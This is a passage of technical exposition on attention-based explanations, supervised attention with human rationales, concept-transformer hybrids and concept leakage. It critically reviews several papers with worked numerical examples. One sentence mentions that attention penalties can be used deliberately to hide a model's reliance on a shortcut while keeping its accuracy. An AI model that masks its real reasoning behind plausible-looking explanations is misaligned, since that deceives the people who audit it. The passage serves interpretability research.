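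They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and how much the output changes when the word is left out. The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, τ was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the leave-one-out measure. On posts about baseball and hockey, it was at most 0.14. When they replaced the recurrent layer with one that processes each word separately, τ with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that mixing information between words causes much of the disagreement.

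Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models. In one negative review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste". They found alternative weights that focused on "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. They argued that a heat map of the original weights would mislead a reader, because "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Similar alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words are strong evidence for the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

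Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without using the part of the network that normally computes them. An average IMDb review has 179 words and word fragments, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single probability, and its success is not surprising. The existence of a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

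They also tested whether the models needed attention at all by fixing all the attention weights to be equal. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. They dropped the news tasks from further tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

For a fairer version of the search, they trained whole new models to imitate the original's predictions while moving their attention away from the original's:

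L = TVD(ŷ_new, ŷ_original) − λ KL(α_new ‖ α_original)

For a yes-or-no task, TVD (total variation distance) is the difference between the two predicted probabilities. On IMDb, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although their attention weights were very different, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615 on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. On the diabetes notes, a model with a similar divergence had an F1 score of 0.690, against 0.775 for the original. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same procedure on question answering and sentence inference, but the procedure failed to produce different attention weights.

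Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word separately. On IMDb, this model scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend to different words. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the original model used those words as its weights suggest.

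The exchange supports a narrower claim than either paper's title. On some tasks, two recurrent models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, so attention weights alone can't establish what a model relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this should concern anyone looking for a single faithful explanation of a prediction. But the weights are not arbitrary, and on tasks where a few words determine the answer, changing the weights does change the model's answer.

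### How attention can move while the model stays the same

Tutek and Šnajder explain how such alternatives are possible. In their recurrent models, the final layer is linear, so its output is an average of the outputs that the individual hidden states would give:

logit = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the logit the model would produce if all its attention were on word i. Suppose the network reads "a dreadful, boring film" and spreads information about the overall sentiment to every position before attention is applied, so that the logits for "negative" are (2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.0). The output is 3.05 with both the original attention (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) and the annotator's target (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Training can therefore reduce the attention loss to zero without changing the prediction or the evidence behind it, which makes the heat map more plausible but no more faithful.

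If the logits were (0, 4, 1, 0) instead, the same shift in attention would raise the output from 1.4 to 2.5 and the probability of "negative" from 0.80 to 0.92. In this case the attention weights affect the prediction, so training them changes what the model uses.

Tutek and Šnajder found that ordinary recurrent networks are closer to the first case. On news articles, the average hidden state alone gave the predicted class a probability of 0.887. Training with the tying penalty reduced this to 0.615, because neutral words no longer carried information about the prediction. After this training, shuffling the attention weights lowered the F1 score by more than it did in the ordinary model, in all ten combinations of dataset and attention type. On short film reviews, the drop was 18.0 points, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary model. When the attention was left as trained, the penalty lowered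 F1 by at most 1.7 points. These results show that the prediction came to depend more on where the attention fell, but not that it fell on the words a person would choose, since most of the datasets have no human rationales.

Deeper networks may be harder to control. In a preliminary test with three recurrent layers, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary model's score on news articles by only 0.1 points, although it lowered the tied model's by 12.8. Transformers give information even more paths to the output. The base version of BERT, a transformer that Google trained on large amounts of text, computes 144 attention maps, 12 in each of 12 layers, so a loss on one map still lets the same information pass through the other 143. Each layer also adds its input to its output, so information can bypass attention altogether.

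Someone could exploit this deliberately to hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. Tutek and Šnajder cite experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues used a penalty to move attention weights away from chosen words while the model kept its accuracy.

### Two tests of what the model uses

To find out whether training changed what a model relies on, researchers have to change the input and observe the prediction. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2019) did this with tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Social work researchers had suggested that tools for finding posts that express aggression or grief could help outreach workers intervene before violence followed. The best existing model often relied on words such as "a" and "on". Inserting "on" into harmless tweets could change its prediction to "aggression", a serious error for a group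 that police already treat with excessive suspicion.

Experts on the community marked the words that made each tweet aggressive, and the researchers trained a recurrent network to put more attention on those words. They then masked each word in turn and measured how much the model's confidence fell. Without the experts' markings, an average of 1.73 words had more influence than the most influential marked word. With them, the average was 0.86, and the share of tweets in which a marked word had the most influence rose from 50% to 69%.

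The researchers also inserted six common function words, one at a time, into 800 tweets. Fewer predictions changed to "aggression" for every word, with the count falling from 40 to 23 for "on" and from 27 to 10 for "into" (averages over repeated runs). The overall F1 score rose only from 0.680 to 0.698, so the change would have been hard to detect from F1 alone. These results are fairly good evidence that the model's reliance shifted, because neither test uses the attention weights. However, the shift was partial, and the dataset had only 329 aggressive tweets.

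The sentiment study by Zhong and colleagues shows that the effect of attention training can depend on the dataset. Their recurrent model predicted how one person or thing in a sentence feels about or affects another. They masked each word to find the one that most influenced the prediction, then checked its rank by attention. On a dataset about good and bad effects, where rationales average less than two words, attention training moved the most influential word from about eighth place to second for correct predictions. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 88.7%.

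On news texts with longer rationales, accuracy also rose, from 62.4% to 68.7%. Crowdworkers preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied. But the most influential word ranked 17th by attention on average, and the words above it held 69% of the attention, compared with the 50% expected from a random ranking. So even after training, the attention did not show which word mattered most to the model. The researchers suspect that the long rationales contained words the model didn't need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over".

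### Hate speech

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) applies a supervised attention loss to BERT. The method, Supervised Rational Attention, trains the model to sort social media posts into normal, offensive and hate speech. BERT adds a marker at the start of each post and classifies the post from the marker's final vector. In one of BERT's 144 attention maps, the loss penalizes the mean squared difference between the marker's attention to each word and the annotators' marks. This penalty applies only to offensive and hateful posts that have rationales.

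They measured overlap by dividing the number of words that both the model and the annotators highlighted by the number that either highlighted. A value above 0.5 counted as a match, and an F1 score summarized the matches. As λ increased from 0 to 100, this score rose from 0.019 to 0.572. The F1 score for classification changed little, from 0.671 to 0.694, with small ups and downs in between.

The stable accuracy is what we would expect if the supervised map had little influence on the label, although it is usually taken as good news because the model gains explanations without losing accuracy. A small influence would also be consistent with what happened when the researchers supervised each of the 12 maps in the same layer instead. The overlap score was always between 0.528 and 0.551. If each map had its own important function, we would expect some to be harder to retrain than others.

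Comprehensiveness, the score from an erasure test, is a more direct check. It measures how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. The supervised model scored 0.417 at λ = 10, while ordinary BERT attention scored 0.447 despite an overlap score of only 0.130. The ordinary BERT result comes from earlier work, so the small difference may have other causes, but there is no sign that comprehensiveness improved along with overlap. LIME, a post-hoc method that estimates each word's influence by removing words and observing how the output changes, scored 0.500 on a BERT model trained with rationales in a different way.

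On Brazilian Portuguese posts the gap was much larger. The supervised attention scored 0.454, while LIME scored 0.909 on an ordinarily trained version of the same base model. The words LIME chose were evidently closer to the ones that model relied on.

Sufficiency, the other faithfulness measure, is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the highlighted words alone, so a value near zero means that those words are enough. Supervised attention did better on this measure, scoring −0.013 on the English posts against 0.057 for ordinary attention. The highlighted words were enough to support the prediction, but the model often didn't need them, perhaps because other words in a hateful post point to the same label. These results support a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that its explanations are more faithful.

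A model with a good attention heat map can still misclassify a post. In one example, a post compared refugees to rabid foxes in a chicken coop, and annotators labeled it hate speech. Attention training moved the weights onto the words of the comparison, and the probability of hate speech rose from 7% to 39%, but the model still classified the post as offensive rather than as hate speech.

### Fourteen tasks and four models

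Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether rationales improve performance more generally. They trained four small language models on 14 task versions from six datasets, which included hate speech, film reviews, sentence inference and recognizing whether a sentence contains an argument. BERT and the newer ModernBERT can attend to the whole text at once, while Pythia and GPT-Neo can attend only to earlier words. The researchers applied a binary cross-entropy attention loss to the last layer and trained each model three times with different random starting points.

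The table shows how many task versions had a rise in average F1 score, and how many of those rises were consistent, meaning that the lower end of a 95% confidence interval was above no change. The last column gives the F1 score with attention regularization divided by the score without it, for recognizing arguments on topics absent from the training data.

| Model | Higher average F1 | Consistently higher | Ratio on new topics |
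|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 | 1.14 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 | 0.93 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 | 0.97 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 | 0.97 |

The average rose in 27 of 56 combinations, about as many as expected by chance, and only ten of those rises were consistent. With three runs per combination, the confidence intervals are rough. Most of BERT's consistent gains were small, between 1% and 3%.

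The exception was argument recognition on new topics, where BERT's score rose from 0.692 to about 0.79, close to the 0.808 it had reached on familiar topics without rationales. Attention regularization is meant to produce this kind of gain. A model that learns the vocabulary of a minimum wage debate will do badly on other debates, and rationales could direct it towards the wording that arguments share. The other three models did slightly worse on average, but their confidence intervals all included no change. The largest gain was ModernBERT's 22% on one version of the hate speech task, where BERT gained only 1%, so neither the task nor the model alone predicts whether rationales will help.

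Kamp and colleagues also measured sufficiency before and after regularization in BERT and Pythia. If the models had learned to rely on the marked words, those words alone should have come closer to reproducing the full prediction, which would have moved sufficiency toward zero. Instead, average sufficiency moved further from zero, the scores varied more across tasks, or both. This evidence against a change in reliance is not strong, because removing all other words leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data. Kamp and colleagues argue that sufficiency mainly measures how the rest of the text affects the prediction and is not a good measure of how informative the marked words are.

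### Training on meaningless targets

An additional loss can raise accuracy whatever its target, because it can make it harder for a network to fit the peculiarities of its training data. Even a reliable gain therefore doesn't show that the model learned from the rationales. To separate the two effects, a researcher can train a second model with the same loss and λ but with random words or regions as the target. The difference between the two models' gains estimates how much the annotators' choices contributed. If rationales raise accuracy by five points and random targets raise it by one, that contribution is about four points.

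Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan ran this kind of control in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* (2020). In visual question answering, a model answers questions about images, and it can often guess from the question alone. Earlier methods had trained models to give more importance to the image regions people looked at, and accuracy rose on a test designed to penalize guessing. Shrestha and colleagues found similar gains when they used random, irrelevant regions instead. They concluded that accuracy rose because the extra training kept the models from overfitting to the usual answers, not because the models made better use of the image.

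The closest equivalent for text classification is a set of models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to have different attention from the original models. The models' attention targets were not random, and they learned to imitate another model's predictions instead of learning from the labels. But on several tasks they performed as well as the originals with very different attention, so good performance after attention training is no evidence that the target was right.

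As a different kind of control, Zhong and colleagues trained a version of their sentiment model to also predict which words the annotators had marked, with no loss on attention. On the dataset about good and bad effects, this version reached 85.1% accuracy, compared with 80.4% without rationales and 88.7% with trained attention. The further gain from 85.1% to 88.7% therefore came from using the rationales to train attention. We would still need a comparison with random attention targets to find out how much of that further gain depended on the words the annotators chose.

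Random targets test where a gain in accuracy comes from, but two models with equal accuracy can still rely on different words. Comparing what they rely on would require running the tweet study's masking and insertion tests on both the model trained towards the experts' annotations and the one trained towards random words. If the model trained towards random words also stopped reacting to "a" and "on", the experts' annotations would not explain the improvement. This comparison does not appear in the tweet study or in the work by Eilertsen and colleagues or Kamp and colleagues.

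## How are the two methods combined in one model?

An attention loss on an ordinary network can improve the heat map without changing the prediction, because information can reach the label by other routes. A hybrid model can block some of those routes by computing the label from the attention weights. *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such model, the Concept Transformer. Each of its attention weights links a part of the image to a named concept, and the label depends on the image only through those weights.

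### Attention weights as concept scores

The Concept Transformer replaces the last part of an image classifier. It keeps the rest, called the backbone, which divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each one. The new part stores one learned vector for each named concept. Attention compares every patch with every concept, using the patches as queries and the concepts as keys and values. The weight α_pc measures how well patch p matches concept c. A softmax over the concepts makes the weights at each patch sum to one.

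Averaging a concept's weights over all P patches gives its relevance:

γ_c = (1/P) Σ_p α_pc

The logit of class i is a weighted sum of the relevances:

logit_i = Σ_c β_ci γ_c

The number β_ci is how much concept c contributes to class i per unit of relevance. The model computes it from the concept's value vector, which is the same for every image, so the β values are fixed after training, like the weights of a linear label predictor.

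Take a photograph of a tern, a seabird with webbed feet and a pointed bill, and suppose it has only two patches. Patch 1 shows the feet and patch 2 the head. The concepts are "webbed feet" and "pointed bill", and the attention weights, with one row per patch, are

A = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.3, 0.7]]

The column averages give γ = (0.55, 0.45). Suppose "webbed feet" has a weight of 2 for the class "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", while "pointed bill" has a weight of 0 for "waterbird" and 1 for "landbird". The logits are then 2 × 0.55 = 1.10 for "waterbird" and 1 × 0.45 = 0.45 for "landbird", and the softmax gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.66.

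The attention regularization is a squared penalty:

total loss = classification loss + λ‖A − H‖²

The designer builds H, a table of target weights, from annotations of where each concept appears, and ‖A − H‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. For the tern, the feet patch should match only "webbed feet" and the head patch only "pointed bill", so H = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. The penalty is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.26. If training made A equal to H, the relevances would be (0.5, 0.5) and the probability of "waterbird" would fall to 0.62. In this model, changing the attention weights changes the answer whenever it changes the relevances.

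Relevances differ from ordinary concept scores because they are shares of a fixed total, so one can rise only if another falls. A concept bottleneck can give both "webbed feet" and "pointed bill" a score of 0.9, but if a single patch shows a black eye and a yellow forehead, the relevances of those two concepts must share the patch's weight. The weights for a patch of open water must also sum to one across the bird concepts, and that patch counts as much in the average as the patch with the bill. At best, its weight is spread evenly, which favors no concept.

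Some concepts, such as a bird's overall shape, have no particular location, so Rigotti and colleagues used two of these modules for the CUB photographs. One compares patches with concepts that belong to a body part, and the other compares a summary vector of the whole image with concepts that describe the whole bird. The model averages the two modules' logits.

### How far the faithfulness proof reaches

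Rigotti and colleagues prove that each relevance is a faithful explanation in a specific sense. Every concept has a preferred class, the one it contributes most to (they assume there are no ties). If someone sets the concept's relevance to zero and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of the preferred class must fall. This is because each class's logit loses β_ci γ_c, and the preferred class loses the most, so its logit falls relative to every other class's. For the tern, setting the relevance of "webbed feet" to zero changes the logits to 0 and 0.45, and the probability of "waterbird" drops from 0.66 to 0.39.

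This is more than a heat map on an ordinary network provides, but the proof covers only the step from γ to the label. The proof also describes an edit that the model itself could never make, because relevances sum to one. If the feet were hidden and all the attention moved to "pointed bill", γ would be (0, 1) and the probability would be 0.27 instead of 0.39.

The proof does not guarantee that the map puts concepts in the right places, either. If we swap the two rows of A, the head patch matches "webbed feet" and the feet patch matches "pointed bill". The averages are still (0.55, 0.45), and the model still gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.66, even though its map now has each concept on the wrong part of the bird. Of these numbers, only the penalty changes, rising from 0.26 to 2.26. So a person who looks at the map to see where the model found webbed feet can rely only on the training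 having worked.

The proof also doesn't depend on the concepts meaning what their names say, because it holds for any λ, including zero. Rigotti and colleagues varied λ on aPY, a collection of everyday objects labeled with 64 attributes such as "tail" and "door". The mean squared error between attention and concept labels was 0.246 with λ = 0 and 0.060 with λ = 5, while accuracy was 61.2% in both cases. Both models satisfy the proposition, but the model with λ = 0 was never trained to make its "tail" column respond to tails.

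Another problem arises before the attention weights are applied. Rigotti and colleagues designed the module so that nothing after the weights could obscure what they contribute, but the patch vectors come from a deep backbone whose layers have already mixed information between patches, as Wang and Lu's experiments showed for backgrounds. A high weight for "webbed feet" at the feet patch may therefore reflect water elsewhere in the photograph. The penalty can't detect this because the weight is on the right patch.

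A smaller gap is that the simple formula describes one attention computation, but the experiments run several in parallel, called heads, each with its own weights and contributions. The published code averages the weights over the heads before returning them. When the weights differ between heads, their averages no longer determine the logits exactly.

Rigotti and colleagues tested whether the attention maps are related to the predictions. They revealed bird photographs to the model one patch at a time, starting with the patches that had the highest attention weight for any concept. The share of birds recognized reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 when the order was random. This is a weak comparison, because any method that revealed the bird before the background should beat a random order. They also recolored a red cardinal blue, and the model responded as one would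 want, though this is only one picture. Attention moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", among other changes, and the predicted species became indigo bunting.

### What the annotations add to accuracy

Rigotti and colleagues report that training attention on annotated part locations greatly improves accuracy on CUB, but they give three different figures for the gain. It is 8 to 9 percentage points in their introduction, 8.2 in the text, and 11.1 in their table, where accuracy rises from 76.9% to 88.0%. When Hong, Park and Pavlic retrained the model for *Concept-Centric Transformers*, they got 75.4% without annotations and 86.4% with them, a gain of 11 points, so the largest figure is probably right.

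The 11-point gain may not be an improvement on ordinary training, because the baseline is a Concept Transformer trained without annotations, which may be an unusually poor classifier. Hong and colleagues found that one reached 27.0% on 200 ImageNet classes, while an ordinary vision transformer of the same size reached 83.3%. In *ASCENT-ViT*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025) started from an ordinary vision transformer that scored 82.9% on CUB. Adding a Concept Transformer head with annotations raised this by 1.5 points, to 84.4%. Much of the 11 points may therefore be accuracy that the architecture loses without annotations and recovers with them.

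The annotations also tell the model both which concepts are present and where they are. A control could keep the right concepts but assign them to random patches, much like the random targets for attention losses. In the nearest available comparison, Sinha and colleagues trained a standard concept bottleneck, without locations, on a large vision transformer. It reached 81.0% on CUB, against 86.3% for the Concept Transformer with the same backbone. But the two models differ in how they compute the answer as well as in their annotations.

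One experiment by Rigotti and colleagues rules out locations as the source of a gain, because the module treated the whole image as one patch. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and the ten concepts were the digits. With 100 to 500 training images, the concept penalty raised accuracy by around 5 points, but with 7,000 images the model reached 99% with or without it. The benefit on small training sets makes sense, because a digit known to be a 7 must be odd, and the network can also learn from the concepts which images of odd digits belong together.

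The concept weights can also help explain the model's mistakes, whereas an ordinary classifier would give only the wrong label. In the digit task, the model called one 8 odd because it put the most weight on "9" and the second most on "8", and the digit did look rather like a 9. The model also mistook a scarlet tanager for a summer tanager. The black parts that distinguish the species were barely visible in the photograph, and the model had put weight on a perching shape typical of summer tanagers.

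### What attends to what in later designs

Later hybrids change the direction of attention, the penalty or the annotations. They include the models by Hong and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues, as well as two that need no location labels: *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) and CoAt-CBM, from *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026).

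| Model | What attends to what | Losses added to the classification loss | Annotations for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Transformer | Patches to fixed concept vectors | Squared distance between attention and target | Concepts, with locations where they have one |
| Concept-Centric Transformer | Concept slots to patches, then patches to slots | Entropy; optionally, squared distance to target | Same as above, or none |
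| ASCENT-ViT | Patches to image features at three scales, then to concept vectors | Distance to target, not squared | Pixel-level concept maps |
| SL-CBM | Concept maps and whole-image concept similarities, combined by cross-attention | Concept loss, entropy | Concept labels |
| CoAt-CBM | One query per concept to patches and a whole-image vector | Contrastive loss on concept scores | Class labels and a text description of each class |

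Hong and colleagues object that the Concept Transformer uses the same concept vectors for every image. Their model builds new ones, called slots, for each image. First, a softmax over the slots divides each patch among them, so a patch that strongly matches one slot counts for little in the others. Each slot then takes a weighted average of its patches, and a small recurrent network updates the slot from that average. After one or more rounds of this, the patches attend to the final slots, and the model computes relevances and logits with the same formulas as the Concept Transformer.

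Hong and colleagues state that the faithfulness proof carries over, and it does for any single image. But the contributions β now change from one image to the next, because the model computes them from the slots. Suppose that in a second photograph the relevances are again (0.55, 0.45), but "webbed feet" now contributes only 0.5 to "waterbird". The logits become 0.275 and 0.45, the probability of "waterbird" falls to 0.46, and the model predicts "landbird". Two photographs with identical concept relevances can therefore get different labels. A person would have to check the contributions for every prediction, instead of checking one fixed table as in the original design.

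ASCENT-ViT keeps the Concept Transformer's attention but changes its inputs. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels is coarse for small features such as a cyst in a kidney scan or the tip of a beak. Sinha and colleagues therefore run a convolutional network alongside the vision transformer to provide features at three resolutions. The model adds information from a few sampled points at each resolution to each patch's vector before comparing that vector with the concepts. This may help the model find small details, but it also brings more information from elsewhere into each patch vector, which makes it harder to say that a weight at one patch reflects the content of that patch.

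CoAt-CBM reverses the direction of attention. Each concept has a learned query, the patches supply the keys and values, and the softmax runs over the patches. For each concept, the weights show how its attention is divided among the patches. Two concepts can put most of their weight on the same patch, and a patch of water can get almost no weight from any concept. The model uses these weights to average the patch values, then compares the result with CLIP's vector for the concept's description, such as "whitish underparts". The concept score is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A linear layer computes the label from these scores.

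This avoids the problem of shares, since many concepts can score high at once, or none can. But the attention weights no longer measure how much a concept matters. They always sum to one, even when the concept is absent, and the score also depends on the image features at the attended locations. Each query can also attend to a vector that summarizes the whole image. If most of a concept's weight is on that vector, its map shows little about where the evidence was.

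SL-CBM first computes a map for each concept. At every location in the image, the model multiplies the backbone's vector by learned weights (a 1×1 convolution) to score how strongly that location matches each concept. A second branch compares a summary of the whole image with each concept. Cross-attention combines the maps with these whole-image similarities to produce the concept scores, and a linear layer turns the scores into a label. Zhang and colleagues also produce a map for each class by summing the concept maps, weighted by the class's weights in the linear layer.

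The SL-CBM paper describes the model's maps as inherently tied to its internal reasoning, but the tie is looser than in the Concept Transformer, whose logits are exact sums of attention weights. In SL-CBM, the whole-image branch also feeds the concept scores, so a score can be high for reasons that its map doesn't show. The class map is the sum of the concept maps, but the model predicts the label from the scores computed after cross-attention.

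### Penalties and the annotations they need

The two penalties that use location targets differ in how strongly they correct small errors in attention. For the tern, the Concept Transformer's squared penalty was 0.26, and ASCENT-ViT's unsquared penalty would be the square root of that, 0.51. The gradient of the squared penalty shrinks towards zero as the attention approaches the target. The gradient of the unsquared penalty keeps the same overall size until the match is exact, so it keeps correcting small errors unless the classification loss outweighs it.

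Both need a person or a model to mark where the concepts are. CUB comes with the locations of body parts. Sinha and colleagues used Segment Anything 2, a model that outlines objects in images, to mark only ten of the 85 concepts in Animals with Attributes 2, a set of 37,322 animal pictures. Kidney scans came with outlines of the kidney, tumors and cysts because the dataset was made for finding them.

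Entropy penalties need no targets, but they don't favor the right concept, just as they don't favor the right word in a text. SL-CBM's version applies at each location and is low when that location matches any one concept much more strongly than the others. Only the concept labels can pull each map towards the right place, and they record what is in the picture but not where. If webbed feet mostly appear near water, a map for webbed feet that highlights the water can satisfy both the entropy penalty and the concept loss.

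CoAt-CBM has no penalty on attention at all. Its extra loss acts on the concept scores:

L = −ln [ Σ₊ exp(s/τ) / (Σ₊ exp(s/τ) + Σ₋ exp(s/τ)) ]

Here s is a concept's score, Σ₊ sums over the concepts that belong to the image's class, Σ₋ sums over all the others, and τ controls how much differences in score matter. To decide which concepts belong to a class, Zhong and colleagues collected descriptions from websites and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, list visual features from them, so the images need only class labels.

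The loss depends only on the class's total. If the exponentials of its two concepts are 6 and 2 and those of all other concepts add up to 2, the loss is −ln(8/10) = 0.22. The loss would be the same if the 6 and 2 were 7.9 and 0.1, so one strong concept can make up for a weak one. The loss also treats every feature on the list as present in every photograph of the class. It therefore has the same weaknesses as CUB's class-level labels, though here the annotator is a language model.

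### What the ablations credit

Researchers usually judge each part of such a model by ablation, removing or replacing it and measuring what changes. In the Concept-Centric Transformer, the annotations have little effect on accuracy. Its best version reached 91.2% on CUB with them and 90.9% without, a difference within the margin of error. Location labels therefore do not always produce a gain like the 11 points seen in the Concept Transformer. Without annotations, though, the slots have no names, so a person has to look at what each one highlights and decide, for example, that slot 7 responds to the beak and upper body.

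The choice of backbone also affects the comparison. The 91.2% comes from Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows. The best result was 90.3% with a standard large vision transformer and 89.4% with a convolutional network. The method for updating the slots changed accuracy on CUB by at most half a percentage point with the two transformers. With the convolutional network, the simplest method scored 87.8% and the two refined ones 89.3% and 89.4%. The gap was wider on 200 ImageNet classes, where the simplest method scored 76.3% and the refined ones 83.6% and 83.7%, close to the ordinary network's 83.3%.

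Hong and colleagues also measured whether the models used the right concepts. In their task, the answer is one of 20 broad categories, such as "people", and the concepts are 100 narrower ones, such as "boy" and "baby". The Concept Transformer got the category right in 92.1% of test images but gave the highest weight to the correct concept in only 73.3%. The Concept-Centric Transformer was slightly better on categories (93.0%) and much better on concepts (83.4%). For one picture of a boy, both models answered "people", but the Concept Transformer based its answer on the concept "baby".

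ASCENT-ViT also shows its clearest gains in the maps. With a large vision transformer, its maps marked 87.2% of the annotated pixels on CUB, compared with 83.6% for the Concept Transformer, and 73.1% on the animal pictures, compared with 68.0%. This measure does not penalize marking too many pixels, so a map that covered the whole picture would score 100%. Classification accuracy rose by one point on CUB and by 0.1 points on the animal pictures.

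Sinha and colleagues added the components one at a time to a smaller vision transformer. Accuracy on CUB rose from 82.9% to 84.4% with the concept module, to 85.2% with features at several scales, and to 85.7% with the full method for merging those features into the patches. These figures come from single runs. On the animal pictures, the same ablation shows accuracy rising from 62.1% with the concept module alone to 63.4% with the complete model, but both score 62.3% in the main results, which average three runs. With Swin as the backbone, accuracy on CUB was also nearly the same (85.71% and 85.74%), which Sinha and colleagues attribute to Swin already handling different scales well.

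Zhang and colleagues tested SL-CBM on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 pictures in ten easy classes, with 18 attributes outlined wherever they occur. They used the outlines only for evaluation. SL-CBM classified 99.1% of the pictures correctly, with a concept accuracy of 90.2%. The strongest competitor, an earlier CLIP-based bottleneck with the same type of backbone, scored 98.7% and 85.7%.

The maps are harder to rank. One common measure divides the area shared by the map and the annotated region by the total area they cover. SL-CBM scored 16.2% on this measure and the competitor 17.1%, even though the competitor's maps came from a post-hoc method. SL-CBM led, with 44.6% against 39.3%, on a measure that Zhang and colleagues introduced, the share of the highlighted area that falls inside the annotated region. Its maps were therefore more precise but did not match the annotated regions better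 overall, and more than half of the area they highlighted lay outside the concept. The paper's conclusion that SL-CBM locates concepts better than its competitors holds for only some of its measures.

On CUB, with a small convolutional backbone, SL-CBM reached 60.9% accuracy, ahead of the two other bottlenecks (58.9% and 51.2%) but far below the other hybrids. Of the three bottlenecks, only SL-CBM made fewer errors when the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that its scores track the concepts better. SL-CBM's higher concept accuracy on this dataset (83.7%, against 69.4% and 59.2%) is consistent with that interpretation, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the maps.

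The SL-CBM ablation varied the strength of two penalties without changing the architecture. A moderate entropy penalty gave the best balance, and a very strong one made the maps so sparse that the model learned poorly. The other penalty, an optional contrastive loss, was meant to make the concept scores of pictures in the same class more alike. The abstract says the ablations highlight the importance of this loss, but adding it made class accuracy and map overlap less stable, and its default weight is zero.

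Zhong and colleagues tried replacing CoAt-CBM's attention module with each of two standard methods for adapting a pretrained network. An adapter, which adds small trainable layers, reached 86.0% accuracy on CUB, and LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to existing weights, reached 85.8%, compared with 89.1% for the attention module. Accuracy also fell when concepts shared queries instead of each having its own, to 86.3% with one query for every ten concepts and 73.5% with one for every hundred. Sharing queries leaves the model with fewer parameters, though, which may explain part of the drop.

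CoAt-CBM averaged 90.0% accuracy across its datasets, compared with 86.8% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image features. With a single training image per class, the accuracies were 56.5% and 51.5%. So passing the answer through named concepts need not reduce accuracy on clean images.

But most of the accuracy gain on CUB did not require the concept scores to match their names. The linear classifier scored 85.5%, CoAt-CBM without its contrastive loss scored 88.5%, and the full model scored 89.1%. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes images and text, whether each picture's highest-scoring concepts fit what it showed. On CUB, 37.6% of those concepts fit without the contrastive loss and 72.5% fit with it. With an ordinary concept loss that treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question, 65.3% fit.

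On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, CoAt-CBM classified 98.4% of the pictures correctly without the contrastive loss and 98.5% with it. But GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the top concepts relevant without the loss, compared with 89.6% with it and 38.0% for CLIP's untrained scores. Giving each concept its own attention did not by itself keep the scores tied to the concepts they were named after. Without the loss, the classifier identified the class almost perfectly from scores that had little to do with those concepts.

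## Do concept scores carry information beyond the concepts?

A concept score can contain extra information even when it correctly predicts the named concept, because the label predictor usually receives the exact number, not just "present" or "absent".

Suppose two species of seabird both have webbed feet. The concept predictor scores "webbed feet" at about 0.58 in photographs of one species and about 0.51 in photographs of the other. Both scores count as "present", so the concept accuracy is perfect. But a label predictor can still use the scores to tell the species apart. With a weight of 100 on this score and a bias of −54.5, it gets logits of 3.5 and −3.5, so it gives the first species a probability of 0.97 in photographs of that species and 0.03 in photographs of the other. This is called leakage, because the scores contain information that helps predict the label but isn't part of what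 the concept means.

Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If a birdwatcher sees webbed feet on a bird of the second species and sets the score to 1, the logit rises to 45.5. The model had classified the bird correctly, but it now assigns a probability of almost 1 to the first species.

### Useful scores from useless concepts

Leakage can occur even if the concept predictor never sees the task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Because the true concept labels are the same for every image, a model that used only those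 labels would be right 50% of the time, but the second network was right 69% of the time.

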